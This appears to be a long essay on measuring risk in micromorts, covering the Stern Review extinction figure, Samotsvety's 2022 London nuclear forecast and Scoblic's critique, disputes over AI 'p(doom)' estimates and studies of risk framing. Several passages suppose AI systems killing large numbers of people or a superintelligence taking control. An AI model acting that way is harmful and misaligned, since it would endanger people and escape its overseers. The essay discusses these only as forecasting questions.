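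Five days later, Geier (2016) repeated the claim in Fortune. In *Don't Worry About Car Crashes*, he wrote that the Stern Review team "believe" there is a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year. He also wrongly converted the 1 in 120 lifetime risk of a fatal crash to 1.2 per cent instead of 0.83 per cent.

Meanwhile, someone on Tumblr had posted a scathing critique, pointing out that the Stern Review had only assumed the number. The Global Priorities Project, where most of the report's authors worked, published an erratum that accepted and linked to the critique, and asked The Atlantic to correct the article. The magazine's correction gave the assumption as a ".01 chance", which was ten times too high.

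The correction didn't spread as widely as the claim. The blog copies kept the old text, and Fortune's article was still online without a correction in April 2026. The science journalist Faye Flam wrote a story about the affair for Bloomberg News, but on 17 May her editors decided not to run it because they thought readers had lost interest in the Atlantic article.

Sandman gives another example of a modelling assumption that people mistook for a forecast. In 2004 an economist at the US Centers for Disease Control fed assumptions about a flu pandemic into a program, which returned 2 to 7.4 million deaths. News organisations widely reported this as the number of deaths the agency "predicted" from bird flu.

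He thinks the mistake did little harm to the report's main point, that people take precautions against car crashes even though a fatal crash is unlikely, and should do the same for global catastrophes. That argument holds without the number. But the claim that spread ranked extinction above car crashes, and that ranking depended entirely on the 0.1 per cent.

### How likely is a natural extinction?

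Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who co-wrote the report, later helped estimate the natural risk of extinction from how long humans have survived. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) start from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the hazard rate is constant, a species facing a risk of 1 in 14,000 a year would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting that long, so they treat higher natural risks as almost ruled out. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would be one in ten, so the true risk is probably lower than that. In micromorts, the two limits are 71 and 11.5 a year. If the record begins with the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, the 11.5 drops to about one.

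Only survivors can study their own past, so humanity might have faced a high risk and been lucky. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by adding a stage at which humans become able to do science, and asking how much survivors would misjudge the risk from their own record. In their simplest model, the strictest limit rises by only about a fifth, because under a high risk of extinction the few species that developed science would mostly have done so quickly and would see a short history behind them. The argument fails if science must always take nearly 200,000 years to develop, but they find that implausible.

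The natural risk of extinction is therefore almost certainly smaller than an American's risk of dying in a car crash, and probably at least nine times smaller. Had our ancestors faced the Stern Review's 0.1 per cent a year, their chance of lasting 200,000 years would have been about one in 10^87. That figure could be right only if nearly all the danger were new and man-made. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give no limit for man-made risks, because our ancestors never faced nuclear weapons or engineered diseases. Our ancestors never faced AI either, so their survival can't be used to limit that risk.

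Five years after the report, the Australian politician Andrew Leigh gave an even higher ratio, saying that a person was about fifteen times as likely to die in a catastrophe as in a car crash. He used the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. Spreading that risk evenly over the century gives 13.6 per cent over an 80-year life, which is about 16 times the 1 in 120 risk of a fatal crash.

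Leigh started from Ord's estimate, which was a better basis than the 0.1 per cent because Ord had offered it as his actual judgement of the risk. But Ord was estimating the risk of existential catastrophe, which some people could survive. If such a catastrophe killed half of all people on average, the ratio would be about eight.

### A month in London

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, some Londoners wondered whether to leave in case of a nuclear attack. Samotsvety (2022), a group of forecasters with a strong record in public competitions, used micromorts to estimate the risk of staying. Between 6 and 10 March, eight forecasters, five from the group and three from outside it, estimated the chance that someone who stayed would die from a nuclear explosion in London within a month. Their combined estimate was 24 micromorts, about the same risk as five skydives.

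The Samotsvety forecasters reached their estimate of nuclear risk by multiplying four probabilities. Scoblic (2022) replied two weeks later in *Nuclear expert comment on Samotsvety nuclear risk forecast*, giving his own number for each. Scoblic studies nuclear strategy at New America, a think tank, and had worked on an arms-control treaty for the US Senate.

| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic |
|---|---|---|
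| Russia and NATO exchange nuclear fire within a month | 0.067% | 0.10% |
| If they do, a nuclear weapon hits London | 18% | 65% |
| If so, a well-informed resident has failed to get out | 25% | 70% |
| Someone still there dies | 78% | 78% |
| **Risk of death for the month** | **24 micromorts** | **about 370 micromorts** |
| Life expectancy lost, with 50 years left | about 10 hours | about 160 hours |

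The forecasters disagreed widely. Without the most extreme answers, their estimates ranged from 7 to 61 micromorts. With every answer included, the range was 0.0001 to 112.5, and the combined figure fell from 24 to 3.1 because a single tiny estimate can greatly lower the result under their averaging method. Samotsvety preferred the figure of 24.

Ten hours of life expectancy is less than most people would lose in work and trouble by moving out for a month, so Samotsvety advised against leaving. Suppose someone would lose the equivalent of 40 hours by moving out. Forty hours is 91 millionths of 50 years, so that person should leave only if the risk is above 91 micromorts. They should stay whether the risk is 24 micromorts or 61. A rough forecast was enough to decide, as long as its whole range was on the same side of the threshold.

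The unit suited this decision because people could reduce their own risk. A Londoner could avoid an explosion in London by going somewhere else, and could also count in hours the time lost by leaving. The destination mattered, because Samotsvety put the risk in San Francisco and most other large cities at 12 to 16 micromorts, so moving to one of them would have removed only a third to a half of the danger. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made his own estimate for the same purpose, writing in *Ukraine Post 8 Risk of Nuclear War* that if the probability gets high enough, "one can strongly consider being elsewhere".

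Nobody could move away from an asteroid that would ruin harvests everywhere, and readers of the extinction comparison had no reason to drive differently. Someone who accepts an estimate of 29 micromorts a day from AI could not reduce that risk by moving either. The asteroid average was useful to governments. According to Chapman, it motivated the Spaceguard Survey, and a later NASA team weighed expected losses against costs before recommending that the government spend between $236 million and $397 million on a search for smaller asteroids.

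The advice to stay was also sound only for people who were ready to leave later, a condition that readers could easily miss. The 25 per cent in the third row assumes that a well-informed person will probably see the danger growing and get out in time. For someone who did not intend to leave, the risk based on Samotsvety's numbers was four times as high, about 94 micromorts or 41 hours.

### Scoblic's objections

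Scoblic's total is about fifteen times Samotsvety's, and most of the difference comes from the middle two steps. He thought Samotsvety's 18 per cent chance that London would be hit implied confidence that a nuclear war can be controlled once it has begun. Strategists have disagreed about this since the start of the Cold War, with hardly any evidence to settle it. London is also a likely target, since Russian doctrine calls for strikes on administrative and political centres. He quoted General John Hyten, who as head of US Strategic Command said that a yearly exercise "ends the same way every time", in global nuclear war.

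His doubts about escape follow from the same view. If escalation is fast, residents get little warning, and many would try to leave at once.

The two sides were closer on the chance of war itself. Samotsvety had argued that countries now had new ways to calm a crisis, and linked to an article about the hotline between Washington and Moscow. Scoblic pointed out that the hotline dates from 1963, and that most of the arms-control treaties that kept the two countries predictable to each other had since collapsed. He also thought forecasters should begin with a conventional war between Russia and NATO, because they can learn from historical near misses. He gave such a war a 5 per cent chance of starting within a year and, if it did, a 25 per cent chance of turning nuclear. Together these come to 1.25 per cent a year, or about 0.10 per cent a month.

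Replying to Scoblic's comment, two of the forecasters said that their readers were unusually alert and would leave early, which accounted for a factor of about three. Scoblic agreed that people who followed strict rules for leaving would have a better chance, but doubted that many would do so or stay away for months. Using the forecasters' 25 per cent in his calculation gives about 130 micromorts. That is still above the 91 at which the person in the example should leave, so his criticism could have changed the decision.

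Neither side had a past nuclear war to check its numbers against. A month without a nuclear attack couldn't show who was right either, because Londoners would almost certainly survive March even if the risk was 370 micromorts. But breaking the forecast into steps let readers see that the two sides disagreed about escalation and substitute their own view, which they couldn't do with the 0.1 per cent.

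### The October update

By the autumn, Russia was losing ground and threatening to use nuclear weapons. Samotsvety's new forecast gave a 5.3 per cent chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a month, a 2.5 per cent chance that nuclear conflict would spread beyond Ukraine if it did, and a 14 per cent chance that London would be hit if that happened. Multiplied together, these give about 0.02 per cent over one to three months, compared with March's 0.01 per cent for a single month. According to WIRED, as quoted in Samotsvety's *Media mentions*, one of the forecasters put the risk of death at about 40 micromorts for the whole period.

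The day after publishing, the group found and corrected a mistake in how it had combined the forecasts, which had made the rise since March look larger than it was. The forecasts were still inconsistent. The forecasters' direct estimate of the chance of a strike on London in October was 0.066 per cent, three times their step-by-step estimate. The direct estimate should have been lower, because it covered only one month.

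Samotsvety now guessed that a reader who stayed would lose an expected 2 to 300 hours of life, equivalent to about 5 to 700 micromorts. That range is too wide for a reader to decide whether to leave based on personal risk alone. The group instead suggested leaving a major city if Russia uses a tactical nuclear weapon in Ukraine, because that would multiply the risk by about ten. A reader could follow this rule without trusting any particular number of micromorts.

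Samotsvety and Scoblic also misreported each other's figures. In the October post, Samotsvety wrote that Scoblic had given a 5 per cent chance of a nuclear exchange within a month, which would mean a 3.2 per cent chance of a strike on London. His 5 per cent was for a conventional war within a year, and his numbers imply less than 0.07 per cent a month for London. In June, a CNN article that Scoblic co-wrote had given 0.8 per cent as Samotsvety's probability of a nuclear attack on London before February 2023. That was the group's yearly rate for any nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO. The group put the chance that London would then be hit at 18 per cent, which gives about 0.14 per cent for London.

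### "Sanitizes the threat"

Scoblic also objected to the unit because he thought that putting nuclear war into micromorts or lost hours "sanitizes the threat". He compared the loss to a brief nap every day, which is accurate, since ten hours a month is about 20 minutes a day. He accepted, however, that a common measure can help people make personal decisions and help foundations compare dangers.

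He argued that a count of lost hours leaves out most of a catastrophe's effects. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people, but the years of life lost don't measure how the attacks changed American politics and the wider world. The destruction of a whole city would change far more.

He was 95 per cent sure that policymakers would ignore a forecast in such "bloodless terms". He also worried that officials who did pay attention might hear that the chance of a nuclear exchange is 0.067 per cent and conclude that the problem can wait, although the expected harm is enormous. He wanted people to imagine a nuclear war as well as calculate its probability.

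As Scoblic acknowledged, Samotsvety hadn't written for policymakers, and a Londoner deciding where to spend March needed a number more than a description of a burning city. But the figures soon reached people who weren't making that decision. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Micromorts*, a comment for the insurance trade on WIRED's article, notes that a young person's risk of death just from being alive is about one micromort a day. It says the prospect of a nuclear detonation "adds only one micromort per day", which would double that risk.

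## Can a forecaster's judgement be compared with an accident statistic?

A micromort of driving and a micromort of AI risk are the same chance of death, but they rest on very different evidence. The driving figure comes from counting deaths, while the AI figure is a credence, or degree of belief, that nobody can check against a count because AI has never caused an extinction. Critics therefore object that using the same unit for both makes a guess look like a measurement.

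### Three ways to justify a probability

Two computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), make the most detailed version of this objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. If they announced an 80 per cent chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for their evidence. They think people forget to ask for evidence about AI because a number looks like the product of a method. In their view, a forecaster can convince a sceptic only with past cases, a reliable theory or a reputation for good judgement.

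Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the past accidents of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Choosing the group takes some judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that for car accidents a different choice might change the answer by only about 20 per cent. Forecasters of AI risk have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. None of these helps anyone estimate whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

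Astronomers can use theory to estimate the risk from asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the large ones they have never seen. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests. For AI, some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level systems need by assuming that it matches the human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this method much less reliable than the asteroid model, and it doesn't address whether people would lose control of such systems. Even the asteroid estimate, which is based on physics, fell by more than 90 per cent within a couple of decades.

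An estimate of extinction risk from AI rests on the forecaster's own judgement. In the 2022 tournament of superforecasters and specialists, a quarter of the AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.25 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 12 per cent or more. Participants argued for months and were offered money for persuading others, but few changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written reasons and found mostly speculation, such as a scenario in which AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

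Such judgements can also depend heavily on how the question is asked. When the tournament's organisers asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5 per cent. When they asked for odds instead, and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median was 1 in 30 million. The first answer is 1.5 million times the second. Trained forecasters may be less sensitive to how they are asked, but a count of road deaths doesn't depend on the wording of a question.

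### Can a track record help?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on other questions can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters whose questions have true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always gives the true probability, and the other does the same except when it is below 1 per cent, when he says 1 per cent.

The cautious forecaster is wrong on only one question in a hundred, and then only slightly. With the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, the two average scores differ by something on the order of 0.01². Detecting such a small difference despite the random variation in scores would take about 1/0.01⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million. With the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it would take about a trillion.

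These enormous numbers depend on the design of the test. Suppose both forecasters answer the same 4,000 questions, all about events with a true chance between 0 and 1 per cent. If the chances are spread evenly over that range, about 20 of the events will happen, but the cautious forecaster's answers add up to 40 expected events, so his exaggeration would be fairly obvious. A test like this can identify people who overstate rare dangers in general. It is much harder to find thousands of events that resemble AI extinction closely enough for the result to apply to it, which is the problem of past cases again.

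In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and columnist Tim Harford (2026) describes an attempt to bring forecasts of AI disaster closer to accident statistics. The psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasters accountable by having them define an event precisely, setting a deadline and waiting to see whether it happened. This doesn't work for human extinction, because nobody would be left to check the forecast. Tetlock is now involved in a project in which AI systems forecast AI disasters of many sizes, starting with the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. People can check the forecasts of smaller disasters against what happens.

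For the largest disaster, in which AI kills roughly a billion people, the systems forecast a probability of less than 0.5 per cent by 2030 and less than 5 per cent by 2050. If the disaster killed a tenth of all people, the 2050 figure would be less than about 0.6 micromorts per person per day. A good record of forecasting the smaller losses would be some, but not strong, evidence for that number, because a faulty AI system that kills a thousand people may have little in common with a superintelligence that takes control.

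Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in public policy, a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons, and that a bare number isn't a reason. They don't object to extinction forecasts as academic work, and they accept that private decision-makers may find them helpful. A campaigner who publishes a figure in micromorts to win support for a law has to justify it to others, unlike someone who works out the same figure for their own use, as Howard intended.

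### The critics of September 2026

Hubinger's estimate brought this dispute to a much wider public. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) argues that a published probability implies expertise and evidence that don't exist. Gold, a software engineer who helped launch the social network Bluesky, thinks most people who hear "10%" from Anthropic's head of alignment science take it for an expert's estimate. During the Covid pandemic, epidemiologists could draw on earlier outbreaks and well-tested biology, whereas nobody has a record of predicting extinctions. Gold adds that Hubinger only graduated in 2019.

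Two days later, Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Forecasters can use physics and centuries of records to estimate the chance of rain, and a hundred years of safety data to estimate the chance of dying in a plane crash. With p(doom), the public has to trust the expert's reputation because there is no method to check. Surveys don't help, in her view, because averaging baseless numbers produces another baseless number. She also quotes the survey of thousands of AI researchers, whose organisers saw signs that such experts aren't accurate forecasters.

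Both are right that Hubinger's figure doesn't come from data. Shendruk goes too far in claiming that nobody has calculated anything, because some people calculate their estimates step by step. The 2022 calculation of a young man's risk, for example, multiplied a forecast of when AGI would arrive by a chance of catastrophe. But those inputs were also judgements, so the calculation mainly lets readers see which judgements matter.

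Shendruk misreports Hubinger's "within the next decade" as "by 2030", which would more than double the daily risk.

Gold accepts that private probabilities can help technical people compare and update their beliefs, but he wants them to warn the public by explaining in words how things could go wrong. This would avoid false precision, but "a serious risk" might mean 1 per cent to one reader and 50 per cent to another. Anyone who wanted to compare the risk with driving would have to make up a number.

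Numbers don't guarantee that people understand each other either. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, once called herself an optimist about AI because her p(doom) was only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor think that is about a thousand times too high for an optimist. They say experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. They would prefer a blunt warning without a number.

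Converting the number into micromorts often adds more false precision. Hubinger's "more than 10 per cent" is a round figure, but it becomes 28.8 micromorts a day, which looks measured. Rounding to "about 30" would at least avoid digits that the original estimate can't support. Geoffrey Hinton, whom Harford quotes, was more careful, telling the BBC that 10 per cent was "not unreasonable" but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

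### Accident statistics need judgement too

The reply to the critics begins with Howard's micromort, which works with any credence. Howard treated accident statistics only as a starting point. Someone about to drive 91 miles in the United States will either die on the way or not. The one-in-a-million risk assigned to that drive is also a credence, though a very well-informed one, because many other people have made similar journeys.

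The driver still has to choose a reference class. At the 2025 rates, the same 91 miles carry about half a micromort in Massachusetts and 1.4 in New Mexico. The driver must also assume that next year's death rate will be close to last year's, which is usually a safe assumption because death rates change slowly.

A commenter on the 2022 calculation complained that its chart put two very different kinds of number side by side. The ordinary death rates came from counting people who had recently died, while the AI figures were predictions of something that had never happened. The author replied that the life table was also a forecast, because using it for the next 30 years assumes that medicine won't improve and that no terrible pandemic or nuclear war will occur. He agreed that the AI numbers were less reliable, but thought the two belonged on one scale.

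Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the lack of a reference class for AI extinction is "a matter of degree, not kind". This weakens the claim that extinction risk and accident risk can't share a unit, but not their main point, because the difference in degree is enormous.

The author also argued that an unreliable number needn't be wrong in any particular direction. If he knew that the AI figure was too high, he would lower it. Narayanan and Kapoor think such figures are biased upwards. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Under the logarithmic score, forecasters also receive an infinite penalty if they give zero probability to an event that then happens, but only a small one for estimating too high. Forecasters who are unsure therefore have a reason to raise their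 estimates.

Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside the reasons why forecasters might go too low. They say the burden of proof is on people who want to restrict AI, who have to justify their high estimates. This may be fair in a debate about laws, but someone who only wants to know their own chance of dying needs to consider errors in both directions. Narayanan and Kapoor also claimed that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger, and one reader of their essay asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the danger.

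Another reader pointed out a difference that better evidence wouldn't remove. Astronomers can estimate the risk from an asteroid assuming nobody tries to deflect it, because its course doesn't otherwise depend on what people do. There is no natural estimate of the risk from AI without precautions, because the companies that build it try to make it controllable as a normal part of making a good product. Hubinger's 10 per cent therefore has to include a guess about how developers and governments will respond to the danger and to warnings like his own.

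### What a tenfold error would do

The commenter wanted the 2022 chart to show error ranges. The author had put his 30-year chance of dying from AI at 3.7 per cent and from everything else at 5.3 per cent, which made AI 41 per cent of the total. The commenter supposed that the AI figure might be ten times too high or too low, and considered even that range far too narrow for something so speculative. He calculated that AI's share could then be anywhere from 0.6 to 87 per cent. The author corrected the lower figure to about 6 per cent, and the commenter accepted this.

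Redoing the sum confirms the correction.

| If the 3.7 per cent is | Chance of dying from AI in 30 years | AI's share of all risk | Micromorts a day from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ten times too high | 0.37% | 0.37 / (0.37 + 5.3) = 6.5% | 0.34 |
| correct | 3.7% | 3.7 / (3.7 + 5.3) = 41% | 3.4 |
| ten times too low | 37% | 37 / (37 + 5.3) = 87% | 42 |

The commenter's original 0.6 per cent would require an error of about a hundredfold. The AI figure could be too high by that much, but there is little room for it to be more than ten times too low. This is because the author's sources gave about a 47 per cent chance of AGI by 2052, and the AI figure couldn't exceed that even if AGI were certain to kill everyone.

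The author claimed that AI was his most likely reason to die young. The largest ordinary cause accounts for at most about 1.3 per cent, so the claim holds unless the AI figure is nearly three times too high. The weaker claim that AI is at least as dangerous to him as driving would survive even a tenfold error, as long as everyone dies in the catastrophe. The lowest figure in the table, 0.34 micromorts a day, is about the risk an American takes by driving 10,000 miles a year.

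### What does a range on a probability mean?

The author resisted adding error ranges because he wasn't sure what they would mean. A road death rate can be measured badly, whereas a credence already reflects a person's uncertainty. Someone who thinks the risk from AI over ten years is equally likely to be zero or 20 per cent puts their chance of dying at 10 per cent, or 100,000 micromorts, the same as someone who is sure the risk is 10 per cent.

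The difference appears when they learn something new. If ten years pass safely, it becomes more likely that the risk is zero, and the estimated risk for the next ten years drops to 8.9 per cent if nothing else has changed. Someone who was certain that the risk was 10 per cent would still estimate 10 per cent. A driver who gets home safely has hardly any reason to revise the road death rate, because one more journey adds almost nothing to the billions of miles already counted.

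A range also shows when a few bad possibilities account for most of the risk. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, an essay for a forecasting contest, Bates puts the chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6 per cent. But he prefers to show the whole distribution, because he thinks "means are misleading" when the chances of the separate steps are uncertain by several orders of magnitude.

Suppose, for example, that a catastrophe requires two things to go wrong, and the chance of each is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 50 per cent. Multiplying the two chances gives four equally likely results: 0.01, 0.5, 0.5 and 25 per cent. Their average is 6.5 per cent, although three of the four are 0.5 per cent or less. Someone who wants to know their own chance of dying should use the average, which is 65,000 micromorts. But they cannot tell from the average alone that nearly all of it comes from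 one possibility, or that finding out which of the four is true would be very valuable.

### Deciding without a precise number

A government that refuses to put a number on AI risk still has to decide whether to restrict AI development. If it does nothing, it is in effect treating the risk as small enough to accept.

Some decisions need only a rough lower limit. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that people shouldn't neglect a credible risk of extinction or of humanity losing power. The risk would qualify if there were a 1 per cent chance that, within a decade, people develop technology they can't be confident of surviving. That would be enough to justify urgent research and precautions. Similarly, the Londoner in 2022 only needed to know whether the risk was above 91 micromorts. Someone still has to judge whether the chance is above 1 per cent, but that is much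 easier than choosing between 5 and 10 per cent. The 1 per cent figure can't be converted directly into micromorts, because it isn't a chance of death.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that would do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader who said that uncertainty means the risk could be high as well as low wanted them to check that the policies would also help if it is high. Applying both tests doesn't require agreement on a probability, though it may rule out most of the expensive options.

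The mathematician and Fields medallist Timothy Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he didn't know how worried to be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he says he is far too uncertain to argue for any particular position on the risk. But he thinks that if mathematicians can reduce the chance of extinction by 0.1 per cent, the work is surely worth doing, because it would save more than eight million lives on average.

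If a 0.1 per cent reduction in extinction risk means a tenth of a percentage point, it is equal to 1,000 micromorts for every person alive. The calculation uses only the size of the reduction, so the result is the same whether the risk starts at 2 per cent or 50. But the 0.1 per cent is at least as much of a guess as any p(doom), and it is harder to estimate because it depends on what a particular group of researchers could achieve.

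Gowers also describes how his opinion has changed. In January 2025 his main argument against the danger was that AI would have to want things before it could want to kill everyone. He now regards his old arguments as ones that come to mind first and have well-known replies. He had also avoided the subject for years, partly because he feared where it would lead. He wondered whether, if he came to believe in a 30 per cent chance of extinction within five years, he could look his small grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce it. Such a chance is equivalent to about 195 micromorts a day. His reluctance suggests that motives can lower estimates as well as raise them, but the list of biases in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay leaves out the downward effect.

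### Stating the evidence with the number

Anyone who publishes a figure in micromorts could show how uncertain it is by adding a range and a note on the evidence. The table includes both for several risks discussed earlier.

| Risk | Micromorts | Range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 miles of driving, Great Britain, 2025 | 0.45 | 0.43–0.47 | 1,538 counted deaths |
| One skydive, United States, 2025 | 4.6 | 2.6–7.5 | 16 counted deaths |
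| A lifetime of asteroid and comet impacts, as estimated in 1993 | 50 | 10–200 | Physical model and counts of small impacts |
| A month in London, March 2022 | 24 | 7–61 | Eight forecasters, without the most extreme answers |
| A day of AI risk up to 2100 | 1.1 | 0.09–4.5 | Middle half of the specialists' answers in 2022 |
| A day of AI risk up to 2036 | more than 29 | none given | Hubinger's personal judgement |

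The top of the driving range is about 10 per cent above the bottom, while the top of the range for the specialists' AI estimate is about fifty times the bottom, even though that range leaves out half of the answers. The ranges also mean different things. Those for driving and skydiving are 95 per cent intervals, which cover only chance variation in yearly deaths. The ranges for London and AI show how much forecasters disagreed, and the forecasters could all be wrong in the same direction. The expert who criticised the London forecast put the risk at about 370 micromorts, far outside the forecasters' range.

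A range needs a description of the evidence beside it. Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to explain their process and the evidence they considered, and praise the 2022 tournament for doing so. They also cite Friedman and Zeckhauser, who judge confidence in a forecast partly by whether its evidence is sound and how widely reasonable people disagree about it. A report could present Hubinger's figure this way: "In September 2026, one Anthropic researcher judged the risk to be at least 29 micromorts a day, averaged over ten years. There are no past cases, and half of the superforecasters asked in 2022 gave answers that come to 0.13 or less."

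Communicators often worry that admitting so much doubt will reduce the public's trust in them. Van der Bles, van der Linden, Spiegelhalter and colleagues tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). In five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, 5,780 people read facts on topics such as immigration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than numbers.

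This suggests giving a numerical range for AI risk instead of just calling the estimate "highly uncertain". However, the experiments concerned facts about the world, not forecasts of an event that has never happened. People may well react differently to a range whose top is fifty times its bottom, and they could reasonably trust such a range less than a road death rate.

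## How do people react to risks stated per day or by comparison?

A 10 per cent chance of death over ten years is the same risk as 29 in a million a day, but people are unlikely to react to them the same way. In most experiments that gave people numbers, a figure for a long period worried them more than the equivalent figure for a short one. Restating Hubinger's estimate per day would therefore probably make it seem smaller. One set of experiments found the opposite, but its messages contained no numbers. There is little direct evidence on how people react to micromorts and microlives.

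### One trip or a lifetime of driving

In the 1970s few American motorists wore seat belts, although most knew that belts save lives. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (1978), suggested that motorists think about one trip at a time. The chance of dying on a single trip was about 1 in 3.5 million, or 0.29 micromorts, and the chance of a disabling injury was about 1 in 100,000. Each safe trip also rewards people for not wearing a belt.

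The average American made about 800 car trips a year, or 40,000 in fifty years. Over that many trips,

chance of a fatal accident = 1 − (1 − 1/3,500,000)^40,000 ≈ 1 per cent,

and the same sum gives a 33 per cent chance of at least one disabling injury.

Slovic and colleagues recruited 79 people, mostly students, through a newspaper advertisement and showed each of them either the single-trip or the lifetime figures. Of those who saw the single-trip figures, 10 per cent expected the information to change how often they wore a seat belt. Of those who saw the lifetime figures, 39 per cent expected to wear one more often. Support for a law requiring seat belts or air bags was 54 per cent in the first group and 78 per cent in the second.

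It is impossible to tell how much of this difference came from the numbers, because the researchers added an argument to each set of figures. The first group also read that wearing a belt was "just not necessary", and the second that it was important. The researchers asked people what they expected to do, but didn't check whether anyone buckled up. According to the 1985 article *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity*, Slovic and a co-worker, Norman Schwalm, later showed several hundred volunteers seat-belt advertisements based on the lifetime risk, but that test also used questionnaires.

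The 1978 paper also describes an experiment without added arguments, though it varied the size of the loss and not the time span. People managed an imaginary farm and could insure it against five hazards. Each policy cost $500, and the expected loss from each hazard was $495. Only 33 per cent bought cover against a 1-in-500 chance of losing $247,500, which would have meant losing the farm, but 73 per cent bought it against a 1-in-4 chance of losing $1,980. Slovic and colleagues concluded that people have a limited capacity for worry and save it by ignoring dangers with a probability near zero. A risk of 29 in a million is about one-seventieth of the probability of the rarest hazard in the game.

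### Floods and earthquakes

In two studies, Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher (2006), *The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication*, found that people saw more danger in flooding when they read about the risk over a long period, such as 30 years, than over one year. Researchers have tried stating the risk over longer periods to get people who live near rivers to buy flood insurance, which they often go without.

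In *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020) tested whether such figures also change what people do when money is at stake. In each of 15 rounds, people recruited online started with $95 and chose between losing 45 cents for certain and taking a 1 per cent chance of losing $45. About one participant in a hundred would actually be paid. Half of all participants saw the 1 per cent chance for a single round, and the other half saw the equivalent 26 per cent chance of at least one loss in 30 rounds.

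| Experiment | People | Chose protection in the first round, given 1 per cent | Chose protection in the first round, given 26 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract gamble | 1,076 | 58% | 70% |
| Flood insurance | 2,076 | 62% | 77% |
| Flood insurance, residents of flood-prone areas | 1,019 | 72% | 78% |

The effect didn't disappear over the 15 rounds, although people learned after each one whether the loss had occurred. It was much smaller among people who lived with flood risk. In all three experiments, most people chose protection even when given the smaller figure.

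The risk in these experiments is almost the same as Hubinger's, because 10 per cent over ten years is about 1.05 per cent a year. Chaudhry and colleagues point out that a 1 per cent yearly risk of flooding is only about 0.0027 per cent a day, or 27 in a million, which most people would probably consider too small to worry about. They gave this as an illustration and didn't test a daily figure. Chicago Booth's *How Can Discount Brands Stay Discounted?*, a digest of business-school research, reports that presenting the same yearly risk as 10 per cent over ten years could help, which is almost exactly how Hubinger gave his estimate.

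Lower estimates would need a longer period to have the same effect. Chicago Booth suggests that describing a flood risk of 0.1 per cent a year as 1 per cent per decade might not be enough, and that insurers could try 18 per cent over 200 years. The AI researchers' median answer in 2023, 5 per cent over a century, comes to about 0.5 per cent per decade, half the flood risk. But people do take some account of the period's length. Chaudhry and colleagues found that the size of the probability influenced people's choices less when the period was long.

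Communicators also can't extend the period for AI risk as freely as for flood risk. A river that floods one year in a hundred will probably go on doing so, which justifies calculating the risk over the life of a mortgage. Converting Hubinger's ten-year estimate to "27 per cent over 30 years" would assume that the danger continues at the same rate.

The closest thing to a test of micromorts is a study of earthquake risk, *Effects of risk framing on earthquake risk perception*. Henrich, McClure and Crozier (2015) asked people to rate five statements about the danger to an imaginary city. One gave the risk as 19 per million, which is 19 micromorts, though it didn't use that term. The researchers treated the five statements as equivalent, but people rated "10% chance of 1600 dead in 50 years" as riskier than the other four.

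That statement differs from "19 per million" not only in its time span but also in mentioning a disaster that kills 1,600 people at once. But the statement "1600 dead in 500 years" gave the same number of deaths and still made the hazard seem less risky. The researchers concluded that communicators should describe rare hazards by the deaths they could cause within a lifetime.

### "Every day" and "every year"

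The main evidence on the other side comes from three experiments with American students. Chandran and Menon (2004), in *When a Day Means More than a Year*, drew on construal level theory, the idea that people imagine near events concretely and distant ones abstractly. For example, people think of moving house tomorrow as carrying boxes, but of moving in a year as starting a new life. Chandran and Menon expected the words "every day" to make a danger feel near and concrete, and "every year" to make it feel remote.

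In the first experiment, 46 students read that a significant number of people catch glandular fever either every day or every year. They then estimated their own risk on a scale from 0 to 100, averaging 22 if they had read "every day" and 5 if they had read "every year". Their estimates of the average student's risk differed much less, at 26 and 21 respectively. Students who read "every year" therefore rated their own risk well below the average student's, while those who read "every day" rated the two almost the same.

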